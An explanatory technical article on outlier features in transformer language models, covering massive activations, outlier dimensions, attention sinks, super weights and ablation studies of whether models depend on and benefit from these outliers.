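# Whether outlier features in language models do useful work that suppressing them sacrifices

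## What are outliers in a language model, and what would it mean for them to be useful?

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. Nearly every such model is a transformer, a type of neural network that turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and then revises the list layer by layer. Most of the numbers stay small, but a few grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These large values, called outliers, tend to appear in the same places regardless of the text. Since about 2021, researchers have disagreed over what, if anything, they do.

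Setting a trained model's outliers to zero can stop it from making sensible predictions. Yet several groups have trained models that never form outliers, and these often predict about as well as ordinary models. Explaining both findings requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

### The parts of a transformer

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of $d$ numbers. The model's width is $d$, and each slot in the vector is a dimension. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model that researchers on this subject often use, has a width of 4,096. An activation is the number at one token and one dimension.

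The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer holds an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. A block adds its output to the vector and never overwrites it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the rule for block $F_i$ as

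$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)).$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. This design is called pre-norm because each block normalizes its input but adds its output to the stream unchanged. Since nothing rescales the stream itself, a huge value that an early block writes there stays until a later block adds an equally huge value of the opposite sign.

Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a simpler version of an older normalization step. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain $g$:

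$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

Multiplying $h$ by ten doesn't change the output. Blocks in a pre-norm model therefore respond mainly to the direction of the stream, not its length. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) starts from this observation. Without the gains, the squares of the normalized entries always add up to $d$, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. An entry can take a larger share of this sum only if the others shrink.

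An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. From each token's normalized vector a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output at $t$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{tj} v_j$. This fraction is the softmax function, and its weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head has no direct way of attending to nothing. It can come close by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is nearly zero, in which case the head adds almost nothing to the stream. The literature calls that a no-op. Since a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, the first token sees itself alone, while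 every later token can see the first.

Training lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Papers report either the loss or its exponential, the perplexity. Lower is better for both, and a difference of 0.01 in loss is a difference of about 1 percent in perplexity.

### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

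In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and plotted the activations at a middle layer. Of roughly 40,000 values, at most four stood out, the largest around 2,600 against a median of 0.2. They were all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first period or line break. The researchers call such values massive activations. Under their definition, which they describe as loose, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state (the vectors of all tokens at that layer).

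Massive activations vary little from text to text relative to their size. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest in magnitude averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean.

Newer models have them too. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 text samples, and 20 met the definition. The peaks ranged from about 120 in a small Qwen3.5 model to nearly 700,000 in Google's Gemma-3-27B, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its peak. One of the four failures seems to result from how the median was calculated. Qwen2.5-1.5B reaches 7,968 but misses the thousandfold threshold because Chen and colleagues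 divide by 13.9, the median for the single token that carries the peak. Nine tenths of that model's activations are below 1.4, so it would probably have passed if they had used the median over all tokens, as in the original definition.

An outlier dimension is one slot of the vector that is large at most tokens, though usually much less extreme than a massive activation. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reached at least 6.0 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. They chose 6.0 because giving special treatment to all values above it stopped outliers from damaging 8-bit arithmetic, and they set the two percentages so that the smallest model in the study had exactly one outlier. Large models meet these criteria easily. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced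 about 150,000 such values, concentrated in six dimensions.

Sun, Chen and colleagues applied this criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and also required it to hold in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger. None of these dimensions carries massive activations.

That separation does not hold in every model. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call outlier dimensions "residual sinks" in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). They report that dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B is both kinds of outlier, since it exceeds 1,000 at the first token and stays large at most of the others. In Qwen3-Next they found no massive activations (the peak was 38.5), but dimension 1572 was still large across tokens. An experiment that removes one kind of outlier may therefore leave the other in place. Qiu and colleagues also describe OpenAI's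 GPT-OSS as free of massive activations, but Chen and colleagues recorded a peak of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, about 7,000 times the median for that token. Qiu and colleagues' plots average over layers, but it is hard to see how averaging could hide a value that large.

In an attention sink, the unusually large value is an attention weight. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that heads above the bottom two layers of LLaMA2-7B give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Position seems to matter more than content, since replacing the first four tokens of a book with line breaks raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity only from 5.40 to 5.60. Xiao and colleagues attribute this pattern to softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. Surplus attention therefore has to go somewhere, and the first token is visible to every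 later token.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token receives, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention. They concede that the 0.3 threshold has no principled basis. By this measure, 92 percent of the heads in LLaMA2-7B have a sink, as do 99 percent in LLaMA3-8B. Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same token, but they can be separated. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that kept the sinks while losing nearly all of the massive activations.

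### What RMSNorm does to a massive activation

The first token of LLaMA2-7B shows how a massive activation affects blocks that never receive its raw size. Take the two average values, 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and suppose for simplicity that the other 4,094 entries all have the median magnitude of 0.2. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 46.$$

The two large entries contribute about 8.8 million to the sum of squares, and the other 4,094 together contribute 164. Dividing by 46 turns the large entries into about 55 and −32, and turns 0.2 into about 0.004.

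The next block therefore receives two nearly fixed numbers and thousands of near-zeros, which retain very little of what distinguished the original token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in the same model. Before an early block writes the massive activations, the tokens that will carry them have varied vectors. Afterwards, those vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1 (where 1 means identical directions).

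The same calculation shows why raw size is a poor measure of effect. If both large entries were ten times larger, they would still come out at about 55 and −32, since they already account for almost all of the 4,096 available. Only the ordinary entries would change, from 0.004 to 0.0004. Similarly, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the peak activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 but perplexity did not improve.

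Deleting the two entries has a far greater effect. The root-mean-square drops to 0.2 and the ordinary entries come out at 1, more than 200 times the 0.004 that the following blocks received during training.

Outlier dimensions act through the same division, but at most tokens and with a smaller effect. If one entry is 30 and the other 4,095 are 0.2, each of the smaller entries would be about 0.4 after the division, compared with 1 without the outlier.

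### Why people want outliers gone

One reason is quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides the largest magnitude by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every value to the nearest multiple of that step. With a maximum of 2,557, the step is about 20, so every value with a magnitude below about 10 rounds to zero. In LLaMA2-7B, that includes more than 99 percent of the activations.

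Dettmers and colleagues found that this scheme raised a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. They brought it back to 12.45 by computing the few outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the rest in 8, with a separate scale for each row and column. Quantization can evidently accommodate outliers, but this method requires running two kinds of arithmetic side by side. Outliers have remained a problem since then. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, larger peaks were associated with larger 8-bit errors.

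Outliers also distort the measurements that researchers use to interpret models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two tokens' vectors are. In the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero. One layer earlier, a single dimension contributed more than 99 percent of the expected similarity between random tokens, so a researcher comparing words in that layer would in effect have been comparing one number. The dimensions that dominated the similarity scores had much less influence on the model's predictions.

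Sparse autoencoders, a popular newer tool, have the same problem. They reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a small number of learned directions that users hope are each meaningful. Users often judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the vectors it recovers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations can put up to 99.9 percent of that variance in a single direction. An autoencoder that captures this direction scores very well regardless of what else it misses. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported score was 99.96 percent, even though the autoencoder failed to explain 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

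### Three claims that the debate runs together

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, divides the literature into researchers who regard outliers as an artifact of the architecture, citing easy ways to shrink them, and researchers who regard them as functional, citing jobs they might do. This is a fair description of how people write, but the two views often don't contradict each other. "Outliers matter" can mean that a trained model depends on them, that the job they do is useful, or that only outliers can do it. Someone can consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third.

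Dependence is the easiest to test. In an ablation, researchers alter a trained model's outliers, leave everything else unchanged and measure the loss. A good ablation includes a control. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) zeroes the largest activations in one run and an equal number of randomly chosen ones in another. But even if the model breaks, that doesn't show that its outliers were worth having. The later blocks learned their weights with the outliers present, and the arithmetic above suggests how sharply their inputs shift when the outliers are removed. The model would break in much the same way if the outliers had begun as an accident to which the rest of the network adapted.

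Outliers are useful if they do a job that helps the model, even if something else could do it instead. A job helps if a model in which something does it predicts better, or trains more reliably, than a model in which nothing does. Researchers have proposed several such jobs. Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret massive activations as bias terms, which are constants that the model adds regardless of input. Others think massive activations switch off attention heads. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers control the scale of the other features, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* argues that they regulate gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each parameter. Fahradyan and colleagues propose that outliers also help the model resist small changes to its input that are designed to cause errors.

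To test whether outliers are useful, researchers have to train a new model with the outliers suppressed from the start and nothing put in their place, then compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. Qiu and colleagues do this by capping every activation at a fixed ceiling. A higher loss in the capped model is evidence that outliers are useful, although the cap may do harm of its own. An equal loss is ambiguous, because what the outliers do may not matter or the network may have learned another way to do it. Final loss can also miss a benefit. If outliers regulate gradients, they help by making training run more smoothly, and no ablation of a finished model could detect this because there are no gradients to regulate once training ends.

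To test the necessity claim, that only outliers can do the job, a researcher builds a component for the suspected job into the architecture. This could be a gate, a learned multiplier (usually between 0 and 1) that reduces another component's output or turns it off. If the trained model then has no outliers and no extra loss, outliers aren't necessary for the job. The result also gives some support to the claim that they are useful, because they disappeared when something else did the job.

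Researchers do not always make clear which of these claims they are defending. Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for training in their paper's subtitle, but they also train models in which gates do the rescaling and the outliers shrink, so their claim is that the rescaling is essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppress massive activations and attention sinks separately without hurting perplexity, and infer that the overlap between the two is incidental. This is evidence against outliers being necessary, but they could still be useful.

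Any such experiment must also define what counts as removing an outlier. Vemula measures size and structure separately. The measure of size is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises as a few extreme values dominate. For structure, Vemula checks whether the same dimension stands out from layer to layer and whether its large values gather at the first token. A model can score much lower on size and keep the structure, so a reduction in size alone does not establish that the outlier is gone.

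## What happens when outliers are removed from a trained model?

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether a trained model depends on its massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they set these values, at most four per text, to zero at layer 2, where the massive activations first appear, and then ran the later layers as normal. They made the same edit at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B.

The smaller model stopped working. Its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Random guessing would score about 40 percent on these tasks, which mix two-way and four-way questions. LLaMA2-13B did little better. Its perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and its accuracy fell from 71.94 to 37.50 percent.

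The researchers also zeroed an equal number of roughly median-sized activations, which did no harm. When they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 text sequences, rather than with zero, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy at 68.94 percent.

### Zero, mean and median replacement

For many parts of a network, replacing activations with zero has nearly the same effect as replacing them with their mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares the two methods on units that respond to grammar. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, the damage from one method correlated with the damage from the other at 0.988 or more. The average activations in those models were already close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly identical. In GPT-2, where the averages were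 often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

Massive activations are an extreme case of the GPT-2 situation. Replacing the largest one in LLaMA2-7B with its mean typically changes it by around 5 percent, while zeroing it removes it entirely. Mean replacement therefore keeps the outlier and removes only its variation from text to text. The result shows that LLaMA2-7B makes almost no use of that variation, but not whether the model benefits from having a huge constant there.

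If outliers are replaced with the median over all the tokens in one dimension, the replacement is an ordinary small number, because a single extreme token barely affects the median. This deletes the massive activation much as zeroing does, but disturbs the other tokens less.

The comparison with median-sized activations is also weaker than it looks because it matches the number of edited values but not the size of the edit. Deleting four entries of 0.2 barely changes the vector, whereas deleting the massive activations removes nearly all of its length. The control shows that LLaMA2-7B can still work after four values are deleted, but not whether an equally large change elsewhere would be just as harmful.

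### Earlier deletions, and the single-weight version

Researchers knew about this kind of fragility before anyone described massive activations. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) showed that disabling a few outlier dimensions in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, made both its loss and its performance on other tasks much worse. Puccetti et al. (2022) repeated the test and found that disabling 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters cut its performance on a language-inference task by nearly 30 percent. They also found that the size of the outlier dimensions at a token correlates with how often that token occurs in the training data. Outlier dimensions in BERT therefore seem to carry some information about the text, which the nearly constant massive activations of LLaMA2-7B do not.

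Dettmers and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models when they introduced their 8-bit method. Zeroing the outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1 percent.

The smallest deletion removes a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations to individual weights in an early feed-forward block, which they called super weights. To find one, they looked for a layer where both the input and the output of the block's last matrix contain a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight is in the row for dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions in which Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

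Yu and colleagues set the super weight of the original Llama-7B to zero. This shrank the massive activation by 75 percent, raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.11 to 35.14 percent. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and left accuracy at 69.22 percent.

The researchers then tested how much of the damage came through the massive activation. They kept the super weight at zero but restored the massive activation to its original value at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to about 50 percent, recovering roughly 42 percent of what the model had lost, but perplexity was still 721. The true recovery is probably smaller. The scores on two of the seven tasks match those of the undamaged model to the second decimal place, which looks like a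 copying error because the model was otherwise still badly broken. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31 percent. The super weight multiplies an input at every token, so deleting it also alters tokens that carry no massive activation. The damage from deleting it therefore doesn't measure the importance of the massive activation alone.

The damaged models shift their predictions toward very common words. In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight about doubled the probability of "the" and made commas about ten times as likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. After the deletion, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 percent. One might expect this from a model that can no longer use the context and falls back on word frequency.

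Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, and the perplexity of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became infinite. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights changed almost nothing, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal.

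The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In the second group, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues used activation spikes and found that the super weight need not be the largest. Removing weights chosen by activation spikes made Llama-3-8B collapse, but removing weights chosen by size did not harm its close relative Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is more likely that choosing by size missed the important weights, a possibility that Subramanian and colleagues also raise.

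Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, report that a very small number of experts are pivotal. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several of these models for individual super weights and set the candidates to zero. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text, and its critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

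Wesel suggests that training methods which spread tokens evenly across experts prevent any one weight from becoming indispensable. But large activation spikes remained after the candidate weights were removed, and Wesel suspects that something else causes them. If the outliers were still present, the fact that the models kept working is little evidence about whether they depend on outliers.

### Models that survive

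The results on LLaMA2 don't hold for every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the same one-layer edit to 18 models. One, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove. The table gives WikiText perplexity for 12 of the others, measured with a start-of-text marker before each input.

| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean |
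|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
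| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

Removing massive activations from the 17 models that have them made six collapse, multiplied perplexity by 10 to 25 in three, and raised it by 11 percent or less in the other eight. Replacing the activations with their mean did little or no harm in every model. For example, when the input had no start marker, mean replacement raised Gemma-3-12B's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, from 24.91 to 26.75.

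The finite value for LLaMA2-7B suggests that the infinite value in the original experiment was a numerical overflow. Low precision is unlikely to have caused the collapse itself. In a related experiment, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of critical neurons made a model produce repetitive nonsense, and that the model behaved identically at both numerical precisions compared.

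Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. Most models without gated feed-forward blocks survived, but so did Phi-4 and several Gemma models, which have them. The outcome seems weakly related to how the outliers develop across layers. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly in one early layer, stay constant and disappear abruptly near the end. In Falcon-2-11B, which survived, they grow in several steps. Gemma-7B is an exception because it collapsed without following the usual profile.

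Some models may keep working after the edit because their massive activations grow in steps. The experiment zeroes these activations only once, at the layer where they first appear. If later blocks keep adding to them, this removes only part of their final value. The outlier may become large again, in which case the experiment hasn't tested what the model does without it.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, provides some support for this explanation. Li held three massive-activation dimensions at zero, or at their median for that layer, after every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama. Holding three random dimensions instead raised loss by at most 0.18. Editing every layer therefore badly damaged GPT-2, which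 was barely affected when Owen and colleagues edited one layer.

But Li's experiment also differs from theirs in that it clamps the chosen dimensions at every token, not just at those with massive activations, so it destroys any information the dimensions carry at other tokens. GPT-2 might depend on that information rather than on the outlier at the first token. Clamping the dimensions only at the first token, but at every layer, would separate the two explanations. Li's figures also come from only eight text sequences.

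The clamp broke all three models, but only Llama-3-8B lost its attention sink. Its share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the freed attention spread thinly over other tokens. The share hardly changed in GPT-2, from 0.547 to 0.550, and rose in Pythia, from 0.640 to 0.713. Something other than the loss of the sink must have broken those two models, so similar collapses after similar deletions can have different causes.

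Dependence on an outlier is easy to confuse with dependence on the token that carries it, as Gemma-2-9B shows. The model forms massive activations only if the text begins with the start marker. Zeroing them at one layer raised perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, but leaving out the marker, which kept them from forming, raised it to 122.60. The model therefore relies on the marker for more than its massive activations, unless they grew back after the layer where they were zeroed.

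### Pruning one channel in LLaDA and Llama

A comparison between two 8-billion-parameter models appears to show that ordinary language models depend much less on a single dimension than diffusion language models do. A diffusion language model starts from a text full of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) studied one such model, LLaDA-8B. In the first half of its layers, one dimension, channel 3848, is very large at every token, up to five times the size of the next largest outlier.

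Removing that channel reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83 percent to zero. When asked about the price of glasses, the model repeated the word "buy" over and over. Removing the highest-magnitude channel from Llama-3.1-8B, number 291, reduced accuracy only from 83 to 79 percent. The researchers conclude that LLaDA has a fragility that left-to-right models of similar size do not share.

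This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence on Llama models. Subramanian and colleagues broke Llama-3-8B by zeroing three weights, and Li broke it by clamping dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, which don't include channel 291. Conzelmann and colleagues identify the dominant channel in their plots by averaging its magnitude over tokens, which favors outlier dimensions over values that are huge at only one token. They probably removed an outlier dimension from Llama and left the model's massive activations in place. If so, the comparison shows that LLaDA depends on its main outlier dimension far more than Llama depends on channel 291, but it doesn't show that Llama can function without its largest outliers.

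Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the collapse to overtraining in the early layers. They do not treat it as proof that LLaDA's outlier is useful, and leave open whether the outlier is a harmful artifact.

### Weakening the first token

These experiments all test whether deletion does harm. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that a milder intervention can help. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, where massive activations emerge at layer 7. The first token's vector then points in almost the same direction for every text, which they call directional rigidity. This gives the first token a nearly fixed key, so attention to it adapts less to the input. They expected that reducing this rigidity would improve the model.

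WeMask, a method from Shi and colleagues, sets some dimensions of the first token's vector to zero in the input to each attention block, starting with those that have the largest learned gains in RMSNorm. The original vector stays in the residual stream. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B averaged 64.43 across five benchmarks without masking. Masking 10 percent of the dimensions raised the average to 64.91, masking 70 percent raised it to 64.63, and masking all of them reduced it to 37.89. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are useful but too dominant, and that weakening them works better than eliminating them.

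There is little evidence that weakening outliers helps. The improvement was only half a point, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same treatment without retraining slightly lowered all five scores.

It is also unclear whether partial masking removes the massive activations at all. When Shi and colleagues masked the dimensions with the largest activations instead of the largest gains, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 80.30 to 49.24 percent, about chance. Masking random dimensions reduced it to 56.02 percent. Yet WeMask, their own method, which masks the dimensions with the largest gains first, can remove 70 percent of the dimensions without harm. The simplest explanation is that the massive activations are in dimensions with small gains, which WeMask masks last. If so, partial masking removes the first token's smaller features and leaves its outliers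 intact.

Full masking removes much more than an outlier, because it blanks out everything that attention could read from the first token in every layer after the massive activations emerge. The effect depends heavily on how many layers are masked. When Shi and colleagues fully masked only the first of these layers, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed only from 20.26 to 20.89 percent, while accuracy on the harder Math500 fell from 43.00 to 38.33 percent. The collapse on the general benchmarks therefore came from repeating the deletion across many layers.

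### Why a broken model does not prove a need

Zeroing LLaMA2's massive activations makes several changes at once, and losing whatever the outliers contributed is only one of them. The model's collapse therefore doesn't by itself show that it depends on these activations, although Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as indispensable.

Another is the amplification by RMSNorm described earlier, which lets previously negligible features determine the first token's query, key and value. The zeroing experiment can't separate the effect of losing two large numbers from that of amplifying four thousand small ones. A cleaner version would delete the two entries but keep the divisor at 46, so that the remaining features stayed small. Mean replacement also avoids the amplification, but only because it doesn't delete anything.

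The later layers also receive inputs unlike those in training. The size of the damage suggests that this matters a great deal. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the number of tokens, which is about 33,000 for Mistral-7B and 256,000 for Gemma-7B. After the deletion, Mistral-7B's perplexity was 26 million and Gemma-7B's was 2.8 × 10²⁴. Li's clamped Llama-3-8B was also worse than uniform guessing, with a loss of 14.1 compared with 11.8.

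A perplexity in the millions after an outlier is removed is a poor measure of how useful the outlier was. Losing a useful contribution, however large, would not by itself make a model worse than one that had learned nothing. A model does that badly only when it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. This happens here because the later layers still make strong predictions, but from inputs that no longer mean what they did in training.

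Multiple-choice results also indicate that some models keep much of what they learned after outliers are removed, even though they can no longer turn it into text. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Wesel's damaged Qwen3-MoE couldn't hold a conversation, yet it still scored above chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These tests compare only the listed answers, so a model can do well even if it gives all of them tiny probabilities. Other models lost more, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B fell to chance on ARC-Easy.

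The remaining problem is that an ordinary ablation gives the rest of the network no chance to adjust. Shi and colleagues ran one of the few tests of how much this matters. Applying the full mask to an ordinarily fine-tuned Qwen3-4B lowered its average on the five benchmarks from 64.43 to 37.89. When they fine-tuned the model with the mask in place, it averaged 62.24, so letting the weights adapt avoided about 92 percent of the drop.

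The recovery was weaker in mathematics. The model fine-tuned under a full mask scored 14.59 percent on GSM8K, compared with 20.26 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this gap may exist because, for these tests, Shi and colleagues masked every later layer during training but only one during evaluation.

Subramanian and colleagues trained the super weights in OLMo-1B rather than removing them. They fine-tuned sets of 100 to 8,192 super weights and froze the rest of the model. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65 percent to about 25 percent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised it to 64.18 percent, although they ran this control only once. Small adjustments spread across whole layers also improved the model. The super weights apparently work only in combination with the surrounding network, so changing them alone damages the model, while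 changing them together with the other weights does not.

The ablations prove that LLaMA2, Mistral-7B and the other models that collapsed depend on their outliers. With its weights as they are, each of these models needs a large value close to the usual one in the usual place, which is a practical reason to protect outliers when compressing it. The experiments do not prove that the outliers improved the model, and still less that nothing else could serve the same function. Qwen3-4B's recovery is limited evidence against the strongest form of that last claim, at least for what attention reads from the first token. The model had already gone through pretraining with its massive activations in place, and Shi and colleagues did not test applying the mask from the beginning.

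## Do massive activations act as bias terms?

Setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero destroys its performance, while replacing them with their averages does no harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues explain this by treating them as bias terms, like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$. LLaMA2's linear layers have no $b$, and standard attention has no constant term either. On this account, the model overwrites one or two tokens of the text to store fixed numbers that later layers use.

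The researchers also suggest why the constants appear at particular tokens and layers. Every later token can attend to the first one, so it is always available. Periods and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. The values appear only after a few layers, perhaps because the model first has to copy the token's meaning elsewhere. These are conjectures, and the study did not show how a network produces such values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later traced the process in detail.

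### How a massive activation forms and disappears

LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Its massive activations enter the residual stream at block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, and leave at block 62. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, they enter at block 14 and leave at blocks 70 and 72.

The feed-forward blocks in these models use a design known as SwiGLU. For a normalized input $x$, the output is

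$$F(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\big).$$

The block computes two sets of numbers from $x$, multiplies them entry by entry and mixes the products. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. For the tokens that will carry massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes almost nothing, so each product is simply one linear function of $x$ times another. In block 4, a few of these pairs are nearly parallel, which makes their product close to a square. $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ then multiplies the squares by unusually large weights, the super weights of the previous section. In a dimension $k$ that carries massive activations, the result is approximately

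$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $s$ is a fixed direction of length one, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification. (The paper prints $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ in the last step, apparently a slip.)

The square makes the block very selective. For a vector pointing in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. In LLaMA2-7B, a vector exactly along $s$ produces an output of $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. The block therefore produces enormous values only for the few tokens that line up with $s$.

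The affected dimensions have nearly the same $s$, so they spike together in fixed proportions. The measurements that Sun, Chen and colleagues published two years earlier fit this well. The four largest values in one LLaMA2-7B hidden state were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3. If the first two belong to the first token and the others to the period, as seems likely, the ratio between the two dimensions is 1.69 for the first token and 1.68 for the period.

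Shi and colleagues removed parts of the Qwen3-4B layer where massive activations emerge. When they removed the feed-forward block, the first token still developed raised values, but these faded in deeper layers. Removing only the normalization before the block left a massive activation, but a much smaller one.

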